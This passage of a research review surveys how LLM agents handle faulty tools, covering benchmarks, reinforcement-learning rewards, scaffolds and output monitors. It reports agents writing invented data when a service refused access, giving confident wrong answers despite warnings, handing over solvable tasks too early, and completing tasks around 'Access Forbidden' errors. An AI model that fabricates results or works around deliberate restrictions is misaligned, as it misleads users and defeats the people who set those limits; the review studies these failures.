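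The reward also gives no credit for admitting that data are missing. If only a correct answer earns a point, reporting the failure earns zero, the same as a confident wrong total, so an agent that guesses and is occasionally right scores higher on average than one that reports the failure.

Training with unreliable tools would test this explanation, but most such experiments have used failures that produce an explicit error message. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, for example, every injected fault was a message that the tool was unavailable. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on requests with typos, duplicate tool names and misleading tool descriptions. The training included no run-time failures, yet it closed about 27% of the performance gap that such failures caused.

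That is some evidence that robustness can carry over to new kinds of fault. But the run-time faults were mostly explicit errors, and a model got full credit for calling the correct tool again, even after an authorization error, which a retry seldom fixes in practice. The training may have made the model more persistent without making it better at diagnosing faults.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, came closer to testing this. They trained Qwen3 models while a language model disturbed up to half of the attempts by making tools fail or return truncated or misleading data, or by making simulated users vague or inconsistent. For comparison, they trained the same models without disturbances using GSPO, a relative of GRPO. The table shows the models' average scores over six task areas on τ²-Bench and VitaBench, and on AgentNoiseBench's disturbed versions of both.

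| Model and training | Without disturbance | With disturbance | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 19.3% | 14.9% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained without disturbance | 28.6% | 22.1% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with disturbance | 29.9% | 25.9% | 86% |
| Qwen3-32B, original | 28.7% | 21.5% | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained without disturbance | 35.9% | 27.5% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained with disturbance | 37.7% | 32.1% | 85% |

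Ordinary training improved both models' performance on the tasks but hardly changed the share of it they kept under disturbance. Training with disturbance raised that share by about nine points, as we would expect if models learn to cope with unreliable conditions only when their training includes them.

The share of training attempts that were disturbed also mattered. On food-delivery tasks with disturbance, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 21.5% after the full method, 16.0% after training without disturbance, and 13.25% when Chen and colleagues disturbed every training attempt. The original model scored 11.75%.

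The experiment can't show that the models learned to doubt false results, because it combines faulty tools with difficult users and reports no separate score for silent failures. The gain may instead have come from avoiding wasted calls and communicating more clearly with users. On disturbed retail tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model made 11.4 tool calls per task, compared with 13.7 after ordinary training, and wrote about twice as much in its replies. If it had learned to verify suspicious data, one might expect more calls.

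## Do agents abandon a plan that cannot work?

When a tool fails permanently, agents often switch to a substitute. They are worse at replacing a whole sequence of steps, and they rarely stop when no approach can work. Warning them about failures in the prompt often helps, so part of the problem is their default behavior. Reinforcement learning has taught small models to retry and switch more effectively, but a reward for completing the task does not encourage them to stop.

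### Switching tools, switching plans and stopping

Suppose the tool for changing calendar events has disappeared. If the calendar has a second editing tool, the agent can use that. Otherwise, it may be able to delete the meeting and create a new one at eleven, which reaches the same goal by a different plan. If the agent can't write to the calendar at all, it should stop and tell the user. An agent can be good at one of these decisions and bad at another, and Kraishan's recovery rate of 39.9% for missing tools doesn't show which of them agents got wrong.

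Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, separate the three decisions with a benchmark called ToolMaze. Each task is a graph of tool calls, with arrows showing which calls need the results of others. They built the graphs from 270 simulated tools and listed every valid route through each graph before a language model wrote the user's request. They therefore know whether the agent can still finish the task after any given failure.

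ToolMaze has 400 tasks, 100 at each of four levels:

| Level | Routes to the goal | Correct response to a permanent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | One | Stop and report the failure |
| Substitute tool | Another tool, or a few simpler ones, can do the same step | Use the substitute |
| Alternative path | A different sequence of tools can replace the first | Switch to the other sequence |
| Combined | Several such choices in one longer task | Switch wherever a failure occurs |

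Agents attempt each task without a fault and with each of four kinds of fault. A fault is either loud or silent, and either transient or permanent. A transient fault affects only the first call to the tool, while a permanent one affects every call. Where alternatives exist, the fault hits whichever one the agent tries first, so the agent can't avoid it by luck but always has another route.

One linear task depends on a tool that converts dates and times, because later steps use its result. The correct response changes with the fault:

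- After a loud transient error, the agent should call the tool again. One model tried it only once and left the rest of the task unfinished.
- After a loud permanent error, it should stop. Another model kept calling the later tools.
- If the tool returns corrupted data once, the agent should notice and repeat the call.
- If the data stay corrupted, it should stop. In this case, one model recognized the corruption but called the next tool anyway.

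In a weather-alert task, by contrast, an agent should continue after a tool fails permanently, because another sequence of tools can produce the alert. The successful agent switched to that sequence, while the unsuccessful one stayed with the broken tool.

### What a warning changes

Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of the tasks when every tool worked. The table shows how it did when tools were faulty, with a standard prompt and with one that warned about failures.

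| Fault | Standard prompt | Failure-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Loud, transient | 49.0% | 75.5% |
| Loud, permanent | 27.0% | 39.5% |
| Silent, transient | 5.8% | 27.8% |
| Silent, permanent | 6.0% | 25.3% |

With the warning, loud transient faults barely hurt Sonnet's performance. The model's weights were the same with and without the warning, so it could already retry but often didn't. The prompt said that tools might fail and that other combinations of tools might work. It told the agent to check whether results made sense and to stop if no approach could succeed. It didn't directly tell the agent to retry, although its sample failure report mentioned a retry.

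The scores with the warning are a minimum estimate of ability, since a better prompt might raise them. But a user who doesn't write such a prompt gets the default behavior. The remaining losses on silent faults are striking because Zhu, Ma and colleagues meant these faults to be obvious, such as a negative number of items or a record updated before it was created.

The next table separates the three decisions, using only loud permanent faults. It includes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the open model with the best overall score.

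| Correct response | Sonnet, standard | Sonnet, failure-aware | DeepSeek, standard | DeepSeek, failure-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a substitute tool | 55% | 70% | 68% | 75% |
| Switch to another sequence | 23% | 35% | 38% | 41% |
| Stop | 6% | 21% | 5% | 39% |

Task difficulty doesn't explain this order. Without faults, Sonnet completed 81% of the tasks with substitute tools, 79% of those with alternative paths and 87% of the linear ones.

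However, the figures for stopping are probably too pessimistic. The standard prompt instructed agents to complete every part of the request and did not mention stopping. ToolMaze also counts a run as failed if the agent calls a later tool after a permanent failure, even if the agent then reports the problem honestly.

GPT-5.5's results show that a warning can also make an agent stop too readily. ToolMaze's recovery rate is the share of runs that met the fault and then took a valid recovery action, including stopping when no route remained. The warning raised GPT-5.5's rate from about 19% to 86% on linear tasks with a loud permanent fault, but lowered it from 11% to 5% on tasks with an alternative path. The warning seems to have made GPT-5.5 more willing to stop without improving its judgment of when to do so.

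### Evidence that doesn't lead to a decision

An agent may fail to stop because it doesn't recognize that the obstacle is permanent, or it may recognize this and continue anyway. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) found the second problem in coding agents, which gathered evidence of a persistent barrier early in the run but kept working.

Giving the agents a tool that handed the task to a human reduced this considerably. The tool changed what they did after gathering evidence, but not how they diagnosed the fault. They still rarely stopped before they had enough evidence of a persistent barrier (0.85% of runs, down from 1.34%). But when the fault was temporary, the tool led one model, Terra, to sometimes hand over the task without a patch, although the system would have recovered after two failed calls. Terra's success on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

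*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports a similar gap in agents that consult information sources. They rarely stopped using a source they had judged useless. Some of the repeated failed edits in coding logs may have the same cause.

These results differ from Tian and colleagues' finding that a hint about the fault recovers most of the lost accuracy. Every task in that experiment had a solution, so the hint also pointed toward a useful next action. When no action can succeed, a correct diagnosis helps only if the agent then stops.

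### Does replanning improve with model size?

Zhu, Ma and colleagues claim that ordinary task completion improves 3.66 times as fast with model size as fault tolerance. They fitted lines to results from six open models. For every tenfold increase in parameters, the success rate without faults rose by 17.85 percentage points, while the average recovery rate across the four faults rose by 4.88 points.

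The six models come from four developers and differ in much besides size. Two of them belong to the same family, Qwen3.5, and have 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. With the standard prompt, the larger model's success rate without faults was 42.0%, barely above the smaller model's 41.5%, and its average recovery rate was 29.6%, compared with 29.5%. In the second set of runs, the larger model led by 6.5 points on success without faults and 3.2 points on recovery, a ratio of only two. Much of the fitted trend therefore seems to come from differences between developers' models.

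The comparison also depends on how size is measured. The larger Qwen3.5 model uses only 17 billion of its parameters for each token, whereas Qwen3.6-27B uses all 27 billion, so Qwen3.6-27B would rank as the larger of the two by parameters in use. The average recovery rate also includes silent faults, from which none of the six models recovered more than about 12% of the time with the standard prompt. These low rates keep the average from rising much, even if larger models handle loud faults better.

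*Bench2Robust* also compares two models from one family, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-235B. On a large set of retail tasks, success rose from 67.0% with the smaller model to 72.7% with the larger one when tools worked, and from 41.9% to 58.8% when they had faults. On BFCL, the gain was larger with working tools (33.5 points) than with faults (11.5 points). The models differ in more than size, so these results don't establish a scaling trend. They show that the ratio between the two gains depends heavily on the tasks, and that fault tolerance can improve more than ordinary performance.

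The abstract of *When Tools Fail* also describes replanning as a bottleneck that neither scaling nor prompting addresses. The paper's results contradict the claim about prompting, since the warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's average success under faults from 26.4% to 46.3%.

### A proposed law of recovery

Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, argue that recovery follows the same rule in models of different sizes. They measure an agent's regret, meaning how much more it loses through failures and computing costs than the best possible recovery policy would. Their law predicts regret from an efficiency score:

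*ES* = *RR* / (1 + *λC*)

predicted regret = (1 − *ES*) / (1 − *γ*)

*RR* is the share of runs that succeed, and *C* is their token cost on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight on cost, *λ*, is 0.5, and the discount factor, *γ*, is 0.9, so later steps count less. The predicted regret is therefore 10 × (1 − *ES*).

Without help recovering from errors, Qwen2.5-14B succeeded in 38.2% of runs and had an efficiency score of 0.312. The law predicts a regret of 6.88 for this case, and the observed regret was 7.17. With FORTIFY, a recovery method that adds supervised training and retrieves examples of similar failures, the model succeeded in 94.7% of runs, and its regret was 1.87, compared with a predicted 1.86.

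Model size mattered much less than the recovery method in these experiments. With FORTIFY, success rose only from 88.5% for an 8-billion-parameter model to 96.0% for a 32-billion-parameter one. This is compatible with ToolMaze's finding of slow improvement with size, but the success rates were already too high to rise much.

The close match between prediction and observation is less convincing than it looks. The best possible policy is unknown, so Vuddanti and Chittiprolu use the best policy they tested as the reference. That policy should therefore have an observed regret of zero, but the lowest regret they report is 1.87, for FORTIFY. Unless they tested a better policy and left it out of the results, the reported values are inconsistent with their definition.

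The formula also assigns positive regret to an optimal policy unless that policy always succeeds at no cost, even though an optimal policy has zero regret by definition.

The law also assumes that the pattern of faults stays the same over time and that retries use limited resources. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu acknowledge that the law can fail when a tool changes during a run, when retries use almost no resources, or when a correction permanently changes the system. Their models had between 8 and 32 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether the law holds for the leading commercial models.

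The law does not account for whether agents stop when a task is impossible. The agents in the study reissued calls until they succeeded or used up their budget, and a failed run adds nothing to the efficiency score, however many calls it used. An agent that recognizes an impossible task after two calls therefore scores the same as one that uses its whole budget. At best, the law describes how efficiently agents complete tasks they can complete.

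### Training on solvable and impossible tasks

Most training with random faults doesn't control which response is correct. A retry may succeed only because the fault happened to clear, and a sensible switch to another tool may fail because that tool also breaks. *Bench2Robust* removes this ambiguity by assigning each training episode to one of three scenarios. In the first, the original path still works after retries. The second permanently blocks one path but leaves an equivalent one open, and the third blocks every path.

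Other calls can still fail at random. Each has a 60% chance of working normally, with at most five random failures per episode and at most two in a row from the same tool.

The training used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on 937 simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer. The reward was not purely an outcome reward:

- A completed task earned up to 1. The reward shrank by 0.02 for each turn after the twelfth, but not below 0.3.
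- An unfinished task earned up to 0.3, depending on how many of the required actions the agent had taken.
- Making the same call three times halved the reward, and making it four times reduced it to zero.

During training, the prompt also included recovery notes, which the paper calls Bayesian Tool Memory, to make successful recoveries more common. The notes contained a list of substitute tools, rules for retrying and handing over, and estimates of how often episodes had succeeded after each kind of error. Training began with episodes that needed only retries, then added episodes that required a switch, and finally added impossible episodes, which made up 10% and later 25% of the total.

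The table shows how often Qwen3-4B completed 402 new retail tasks with faults, using either the standard tools or a set with five added alternatives.

| Model | Standard tools, no notes | Standard tools, notes | Added tools, no notes | Added tools, notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.1% | 36.9% | 31.9% | 43.6% |
| After training | 26.4% | 40.8% | 38.8% | 45.5% |

Training improved recovery by 6.3 points with the standard tools and no notes, so the model had learned something that no longer depended on the notes. The notes alone improved recovery by 16.8 points. Neither brought performance close to the 64.3% that the original model achieved when every tool worked.

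It is hard to tell which part of the training in *Bench2Robust* helped. On the full task set, a model trained with ordinary GRPO scored 23.0% under faults, compared with 23.2% before training, but the paper doesn't specify whether the GRPO run included injected faults. The advantage of the paper's method over ordinary GRPO could therefore come from practice with faults, the three scenarios, the notes or the changed reward. The main result also rests on a single training run.

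The examples suggest that the original model sometimes gave up too early. In one, its first attempt to identify a customer returned a garbled response, and it immediately transferred the customer to a human, although it could have looked the customer up by email. On the same task, the trained model later received an error when it requested an order's details, then found the information through another tool. The two runs may have contained different faults, so they illustrate the behavior without measuring it.

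The tests include only tasks that the model could still complete, so they can't show whether it learned to stop when a task is impossible. The underlying benchmarks check whether the agent has done what the user asked. No response to an impossible task can pass that check, so an agent that quickly and honestly reports the problem scores the same as one that keeps searching for a long time.

The trained model handed over more often after the impossible episodes began, in 33.3% of cases compared with 23.7% before. At most a quarter of the episodes were impossible, so it apparently handed over some tasks that could still be completed. The paper treats the handoff rate only as a check on the training.

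*AgentAbstain* (2026) is a benchmark that gives agents credit for stopping. When a necessary tool keeps failing and no alternative exists, the agent must report the failure and state that it can't complete the task or produce a reliable result. Inventing the missing information or presenting a workaround as a complete answer earns no credit.

### Why a completion reward favors persistence

Suppose an agent has probability *p* of finishing a task if it continues. If it is rewarded only for completion, continuing is worth *p* on average and stopping is worth zero, so the agent should continue as long as *p* is above zero, even if success is extremely unlikely.

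Under plain GRPO, a model can learn persistence from solvable tasks, where a fifth try sometimes succeeds, and then apply it to tasks where no try will. Impossible tasks don't teach persistence directly, because plain GRPO provides no learning signal when every rollout in a group fails.

Partial credit can add a direct incentive to continue. Under *Bench2Robust*'s reward, an agent that completes half of the required actions before failing receives 0.15, while one that stops after a quarter receives 0.075. The turn penalty applies only to completed tasks, so an agent that fails the task is penalized for continuing only if it repeats calls.

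The obvious remedy is to reward stopping. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) formalizes this for written reasoning by adding an action that ends the attempt and earns a fixed reward between 0 and 1. If stopping earns 0.2, success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the agent should stop when its chance of success falls below 20%.

Such rewards are hard to set. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a reward of just 0.05 for refusing led search agents trained from scratch to refuse 99.9% of the time. This is probably because refusing yields more reward on average than trying whenever the chance of success is below 5%, which may be common early in training. Once every attempt in a group is a refusal, the agent no longer samples successes it could learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) notes that several earlier studies had reported an "abstention trap" or vanishing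 gradients. *Bench2Robust* left out a stopping reward over concerns that it would encourage agents to give up too early.

Another option is to reward stopping only when the task is impossible. Let *u* be the probability that it is impossible, given what the agent has seen, and let *p* now be the chance of finishing if it isn't. If correct stopping and finishing each earn 1, stopping is worth *u* and continuing is worth (1 − *u*)*p*. With *p* = 0.8, the agent should continue after a first error that leaves *u* at 0.1, because 0.72 is greater than 0.1. It should stop once *u* rises above about 0.44, perhaps after several alternatives have failed. *Bench2Robust*'s scenarios provide the labels needed for this reward, so an experiment could test whether the reward teaches agents to stop without making them give up on solvable tasks.

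### When another attempt can do harm

The calculation changes if an action can't be undone. Suppose a payment request times out, with a 30% chance that the payment went through anyway. A retry then has a 70% chance of completing the payment and a 30% chance of duplicating it. If a duplicate payment does three times as much harm as a completed payment does good, the average value of retrying is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. The agent should first check whether the payment went through, since looking up a transaction changes nothing.

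Training in a simulator can teach agents to repeat failed calls that would be unsafe to repeat in a real system. *Bench2Robust* assumes, as an acknowledged simplification, that a call returning an explicit error never takes effect, so the agent can repeat a timed-out cancellation without any risk of doing it twice. In ToolMaze, the examples of silent failures include a completed booking with no confirmation number. If the fault is transient, the correct response in the benchmark is to repeat the call, but repeating a real booking could reserve a second room.

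An obstacle may also be a deliberate restriction, in which case working around it is wrong even if it would complete the task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns more generally that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

Neither benchmark makes this distinction. ToolMaze's permanent errors include "Access Forbidden" and "Account Suspended", and an agent that gets either error still earns credit for completing the task another way. In *Bench2Robust*, random authorization errors usually clear when the agent repeats the call. The reinforcement-trained model scored about 10 points higher on these errors than the original model when both had the notes, but some of that gain may come from learning to retry requests that a real service has refused for good reason.

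## Does recovery carry over to other scaffolds and benchmarks?

The best current models resolve almost every issue in SWE-bench Verified with a scaffold that has no retry, reflection or search program. Scaffolds still help on other tasks. Small open models recover more often when the scaffold presents an error differently, and recent commercial models report false data unless an outside check stops them. In one controlled test, which covered only explicit errors, recovery learned with one set of tools carried over to new tools. Several common features of benchmarks make recovery look easier than it would be in real use.

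### Coding with a minimal scaffold

mini-SWE-agent is a coding agent with a deliberately simple scaffold. Its only tool is bash, the standard command line. Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, describes a core loop of 100 lines that asks the model for a command, runs it and returns the output. The whole program is much longer, at about 9,000 lines of Python according to Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, but the maintainers of SWE-bench describe its structure as a plain ReAct loop.

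Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that, with this scaffold, Claude Opus 5 resolved 97.0% of the 500 issues, DeepSeek V4 Pro 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, resolved 54.4%. Model size doesn't explain all of this progress, since the 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3.6 and Qwen 3.8 scored 70.0% and 86.0%. Vals AI no longer tests new models on the benchmark because scores have reached its ceiling.

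When a command fails in these runs, the model has to work out what to do next. The best models therefore don't need a separate recovery program for ordinary software repair. But the scores don't show how often commands failed, so a model could have improved by making fewer mistakes rather than by recovering better.

Vals AI also tested two models in their makers' own scaffolds:

| Model and scaffold | Issues resolved | Cost per issue | Time per issue |
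|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 | 9 min 27 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 | 2 min 15 s |
| GPT-5.5, mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 | 7 min 6 s |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 | 1 min 49 s |

Both models scored higher in the simpler scaffold, but they also worked about four times as long and cost two to three times as much. The extra work may explain the higher scores. Chance may also contribute. Woo and colleagues cite a finding that scores on this benchmark vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs.

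Comparisons between old and new models are less controlled. The issues are public, so newer models may have seen some of the fixes in training. The scaffold has also changed from version 1, which extracted commands from the model's text, to version 2, which uses tool calls. According to SWE-bench, results from the two versions aren't necessarily comparable. Recovery is also relatively easy in this setting, because most failed Bash commands return an explicit error and the agent works in an isolated container, where mistakes do little harm.

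A direct test would run an older and a newer model with and without the same retry or reflection steps, at equal cost. If the steps helped the older model much more, the newer model's training probably taught it some of what the steps provide. The tasks would need to be hard enough to leave both models room to improve, because a scaffold can add at most 3 points to a score of 97%.

### Where the error message appears

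A scaffold can also affect recovery without retrying anything itself. Woo and colleagues tested whether the position of an error message changes what a model does next, using 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They ran the models on a deterministic engine, which always gives the same output for the same input, so random variation could not explain a difference between two ways of presenting the error.

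The researchers' first study used 60 invented scenarios with read-only tools that looked up flights, parcels and similar data. Each scenario had three versions, with a transient, fixable or unrecoverable error. The researchers either left the error in the tool's message or moved it into the user's message as a note from the tool runtime. When they moved it, they also deleted the failed call and the original error from the conversation. In half the conditions, they added a sentence of guidance, such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed."

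The table shows how often three of the models took the correct action.

| Model and correct action | Tool message | Tool message, with guidance | User message | User message, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, repeat the call | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, stop | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, repeat the call | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, stop | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
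| Llama-3.1-8B, repeat the call | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, stop | 2% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Five of the six models in the main experiment rarely retried after a transient error in the tool message. Moving the error raised their retry rate to at least 95%, even without guidance. The models could therefore retry, but they seldom did in an ordinary agent loop.

Moving the error did not always improve a model's judgment. Qwen3-8B also began to repeat calls that could never work, and Qwen2.5-7B stopped in only 30% of unrecoverable cases, down from 100%. Llama-3.1-8B, the exception among the six, almost never stopped after an unrecoverable error, so its 98% on transient errors doesn't show that it could tell when a retry was worthwhile. Adding guidance fixed the problem for the two Qwen models, but the guidance told them what to do, so those scores measure how well a model follows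 instructions rather than how well it diagnoses errors.

Llama kept calling the tool in all 60 cases where the note ended with "Do not call any tool again." When the researchers put the message in a new user turn after the failed call and its error, Llama stopped in 59 of 60 cases.

### Keeping the failed call in view

A second study used new scenarios to compare five ways of presenting a failure. The note describing the failed call and the error had the same wording wherever it appeared.

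| Failed call and error | What the researchers added |
|---|---|
| Kept | Nothing |
| Kept | Guidance at the end of the tool message |
| Deleted | Note and guidance at the end of the user's request |
| Kept | Note and guidance in a new user turn |
| Deleted | Note and guidance in a new user turn |

Woo and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a new turn could preserve the failed exchange and keep the benefit of the note. On average, the new turn did slightly better than deleting the exchange and extending the user's request, by 3.9 points for the smaller models and 5.3 for the larger ones. This difference came entirely from two Llama models. One of them, Llama-3.3-70B, stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors with the original conversation, 2% when the note replaced the failed exchange, and 100% with the new turn.

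The researchers also inserted errors at 30 places in real coding sessions. A new turn raised the share of correct actions by 34 percentage points over the original conversation for each of the two models tested. Keeping the failed exchange instead of deleting it gave Qwen3.6-27B a higher share of correct actions (57.8% against 45.6%), but the 4.4-point difference for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could easily be due to chance. All 30 places came from six sessions, so the results may not hold for other work.

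Other research suggests that keeping a record of a failed call can make a model more likely to repeat it. Woo and colleagues cite an experiment on very small models (at most 1.7 billion parameters) in which such a record raised the probability of repeating the call from 0.06 to 0.54. Describing the failure removed about three quarters of that effect. The wording of the record may therefore matter as much as whether the scaffold keeps it.

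### The same method on two benchmarks

In their third study, Woo and colleagues built the new-turn method into an inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine had to detect and classify errors itself, using rules written before the researchers examined ToolMaze. The table shows the share of ToolMaze runs that passed.

| Models | Fault | Method off | Method on |
|---|---|---|---|
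| 7–8 billion parameters | None | 61.0% | 60.0% |
| 7–8 billion parameters | Transient | 2.7% | 28.3% |
| 7–8 billion parameters | Permanent | 48.3% | 51.0% |
| 32–70 billion parameters | None | 83.0% | 86.0% |
| 32–70 billion parameters | Transient | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| 32–70 billion parameters | Permanent | 51.0% | 62.0% |

The method added an average of 14.2 points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones across the two faults, both explicit. The tasks were ToolMaze's simplest, with a single route to the goal, so an agent could pass under a permanent fault only by stopping.

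On Kraishan's tasks with explicit errors, the method lowered the score by 1.1 points for the smaller models and raised it by 0.5 for the larger ones, both within the range of chance. Woo and colleagues point out that the method affects a single decision, while Kraishan's score depends on the final state of a whole task. There was also little room for improvement, since only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery in Kraishan's own trials. The engine classes that error as ambiguous and so gives no guidance for it.

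Better information about the fault helped more than better placement of the guidance. When a program that knew the type of every injected fault added guidance to the tool message, the models' pass rates on ToolMaze were 16.8 to 18.5 points higher than with the engine's method. The engine's rules had supplied the right guidance for only 29.8% of the explicit errors and no guidance for 66.3%.

A small test with a real coding agent suggests that the method can also prevent invented results. Two Qwen3 models had to fetch data from a service that refused access. The agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the method on, but in only 7 of 12 with it off, and in the other 5 it wrote a result file with invented data. When the service failed only briefly, the 32-billion-parameter model completed more tasks with the method than without it, but the 8-billion-parameter model completed fewer.

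### Outcome monitors for silent failures

Moving an error message can't help when the tool returns no error. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a program that checks each tool result against patterns in normal outputs, such as prices that are always positive or a result that repeats the requested order number. If a result breaks a pattern, the program leaves it in place and adds a message that names the problem and lists tools that might help. The agent then decides what to do.

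In tests of four DeepSeek and Qwen models on 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, an external signal raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1%. With the signal, 62 runs that had failed now succeeded, and 7 that had succeeded now failed. A separate test on MiniMax M3 gave a similar improvement, from 5 to 20 of 80 tasks. The prompt already told every agent to inspect unexpected outputs, and the benefit remained when the DeepSeek models had more room to reason, so the signal evidently provided something that instructions and reasoning did not.

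The list of tools seems to have been the useful part. In a follow-up experiment, a warning without the list did no better than no warning, and restoring the list added 11.4 points. Naming the pattern the result had broken made no detectable difference, though the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about 18 points. Tian and colleagues' hints may have helped partly for the same reason, since some could also suggest a next step.

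How much the monitor helped depended on how the fault affected the task. In a simulated shop, it raised one model's completions from 6 to 20 of 50 tasks when an order showed an invalid status, but completions stayed at 35 of 50 when the payment figures didn't add up. On AppWorld, the agent completed 25 of 32 tasks with or without the monitor, because most faults didn't prevent success.

Monitors also miss faults that their patterns don't cover. They detected about 46% of a set of faults based on reported production incidents. They caught 25 of 30 errors in structured values but only 6 of 27 in plausible text, and task completion didn't improve.

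### Warnings and enforcement

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) found in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* that many agents report a suspect result even after a warning. They studied services that ignore part of a request, such as a misnamed filter, and still return a believable number. Eleven of the 15 public research services they probed silently mishandled at least one plausible mistake.

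Nothing in such a response looks wrong, so their scaffold, SilentGuard, sends extra queries. For two conditions *A* and *B*, the counts should satisfy

*N*(*A* and *B*) + *N*(*A* and not *B*) = *N*(*A*)

Suppose a catalog has 120 samples from mice, of which 30 are from the liver. A query for the liver samples should return 30 and a query for all the others should return 90, which add up to 120. If the service ignores the liver filter, both queries return 120, and the sum of 240 shows the error. SilentGuard then withholds the number, since it accepts only counts that pass this check.

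The table shows the share of faulty runs that ended in a wrong answer.

| Models | No check | Warning | Warning and permission not to answer | Result withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open models, average | 74.0% | 70.1% | 18.2% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

The open models often responded to the warning by lowering their stated confidence, which fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43, but most still gave the number. An explicit option to say that the answer could not be determined helped a lot, though the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% across models. With a warning, Sol did much better than the other models, so some models can use such evidence without enforcement. But the warning also lowered Sol's accuracy on fault-free tasks from 98.6%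 to 77.8%.

Withholding the result prevents errors but doesn't produce many correct answers. For the open models, correct answers under faults fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, because the agent usually said it couldn't determine the count. An alternative version recounted the records by another route and substituted its own figure. It worked well on the faults it was designed for, but on new kinds of fault it returned 49 wrong repairs marked as verified.

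A simpler check did lead to recovery. Dip and colleagues gave agents slightly wrong documentation for nine real services, and without protection only 3.5% of answers were correct. When the scaffold rejected any parameter missing from a service's published list, 70.8% were correct. This turned silent failures into explicit errors that the agent could repair before the request ran. The check couldn't help when the parameter was valid but its value had the wrong format.

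SilentGuard and outcome monitors can't replace each other. The monitors' learned patterns flagged a problem in only 3.5% of Dip and colleagues' faulty runs, because a wrong count is still a positive number in the right format. SilentGuard could only warn about ToolMaze's silent faults, because they don't allow exact checks like the one above.

### Reminding agents that they are stuck

Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, tested the effect of reminding coding agents when they repeat themselves or persist with an unproductive approach. Their program, ToolPulse, monitored SWE-agent as it worked on 90 bugs in Python, C++ and Java with three models. Each model attempted every bug once without help and once with each of four kinds of help, for a total of 1,350 trajectories.

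Agents made a substantive correction after 67.8% of brief reminders. The rate was 59.2% when the reminder included fixed advice, 56.1% when another model wrote advice for the situation, and 52.6% when the program reorganized the tool's output around the reminder. More elaborate help was no better overall, but fixed advice worked well when the remedy was simple, such as checking a file before editing it again.

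An agent might also have changed course without a reminder. In a pilot study with 30 Python bugs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, working without help, made the same call twice in a row on three occasions, and each time it chose a different call next. With reminders, it chose a different call in 58% to 89% of cases. The numbers are small, but the response rates alone can't show that the reminders caused the corrections.

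The effect on repairs was negligible. Across the three models, agents fixed 101 of 270 bugs without help, 105 with brief reminders and 99 to 104 with the other kinds of help. With brief reminders, they fixed 15 bugs they had missed without help, but missed 11 they had fixed before. Liu and colleagues' monitor had done better, but they tested it on cases where an agent had already run into problems several times, which left more room for improvement.

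Reminders can also interrupt a sensible recovery. In one pilot case, a testing package was missing. The agent without reminders installed it, while the agent with reminders first tried to write alternative code and returned to installing the package only after more failures. Yang and colleagues concluded that a reminder should come only after an error recurs and the agent has had a chance to respond.

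### Training on one set of tools, testing on another

These scaffolds can be used with any model, but trained recovery has to work when the tools, the wording of errors or the type of failure differ from those in training.

Zhu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that recovery carries over to new tools. After outcome training on other tools, their model corrected a larger share of its failed calls on BFCL, an increase of 14 percentage points. Fission-GRPO's gains on simulated customer service are weaker evidence of transfer because those scores cover whole tasks rather than error recovery alone.

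Recovery may carry over less well to new error wording than to new tools. Coding agents report similar failures in different ways. In the examples that Woo and colleagues recorded, Qwen Code lists an exit code below the command, Codex writes "Process exited with code" and a number, and OpenCode returns a structured error object. A model trained in one scaffold may learn to respond to that scaffold's phrases. Hao and colleagues' collapsed model could still call tools in one format but not in another, which shows how closely a skill can depend on format.

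Handwritten recovery rules have the same weakness. Woo and colleagues based theirs on the error messages of common programming languages and libraries, but the rules gave guidance for only a third of ToolMaze's explicit errors.

Evidence on new types of failure is more mixed. In *AgentRobustBench*, training on confusing requests also helped with run-time failures, but most of those failures returned an explicit error. Dip and colleagues report that a small model fine-tuned to refuse suspect answers also refused on unseen faults, but only when it received the result of SilentGuard's check. The model had learned how to respond to evidence of a fault but still depended on the scaffold to find the fault.

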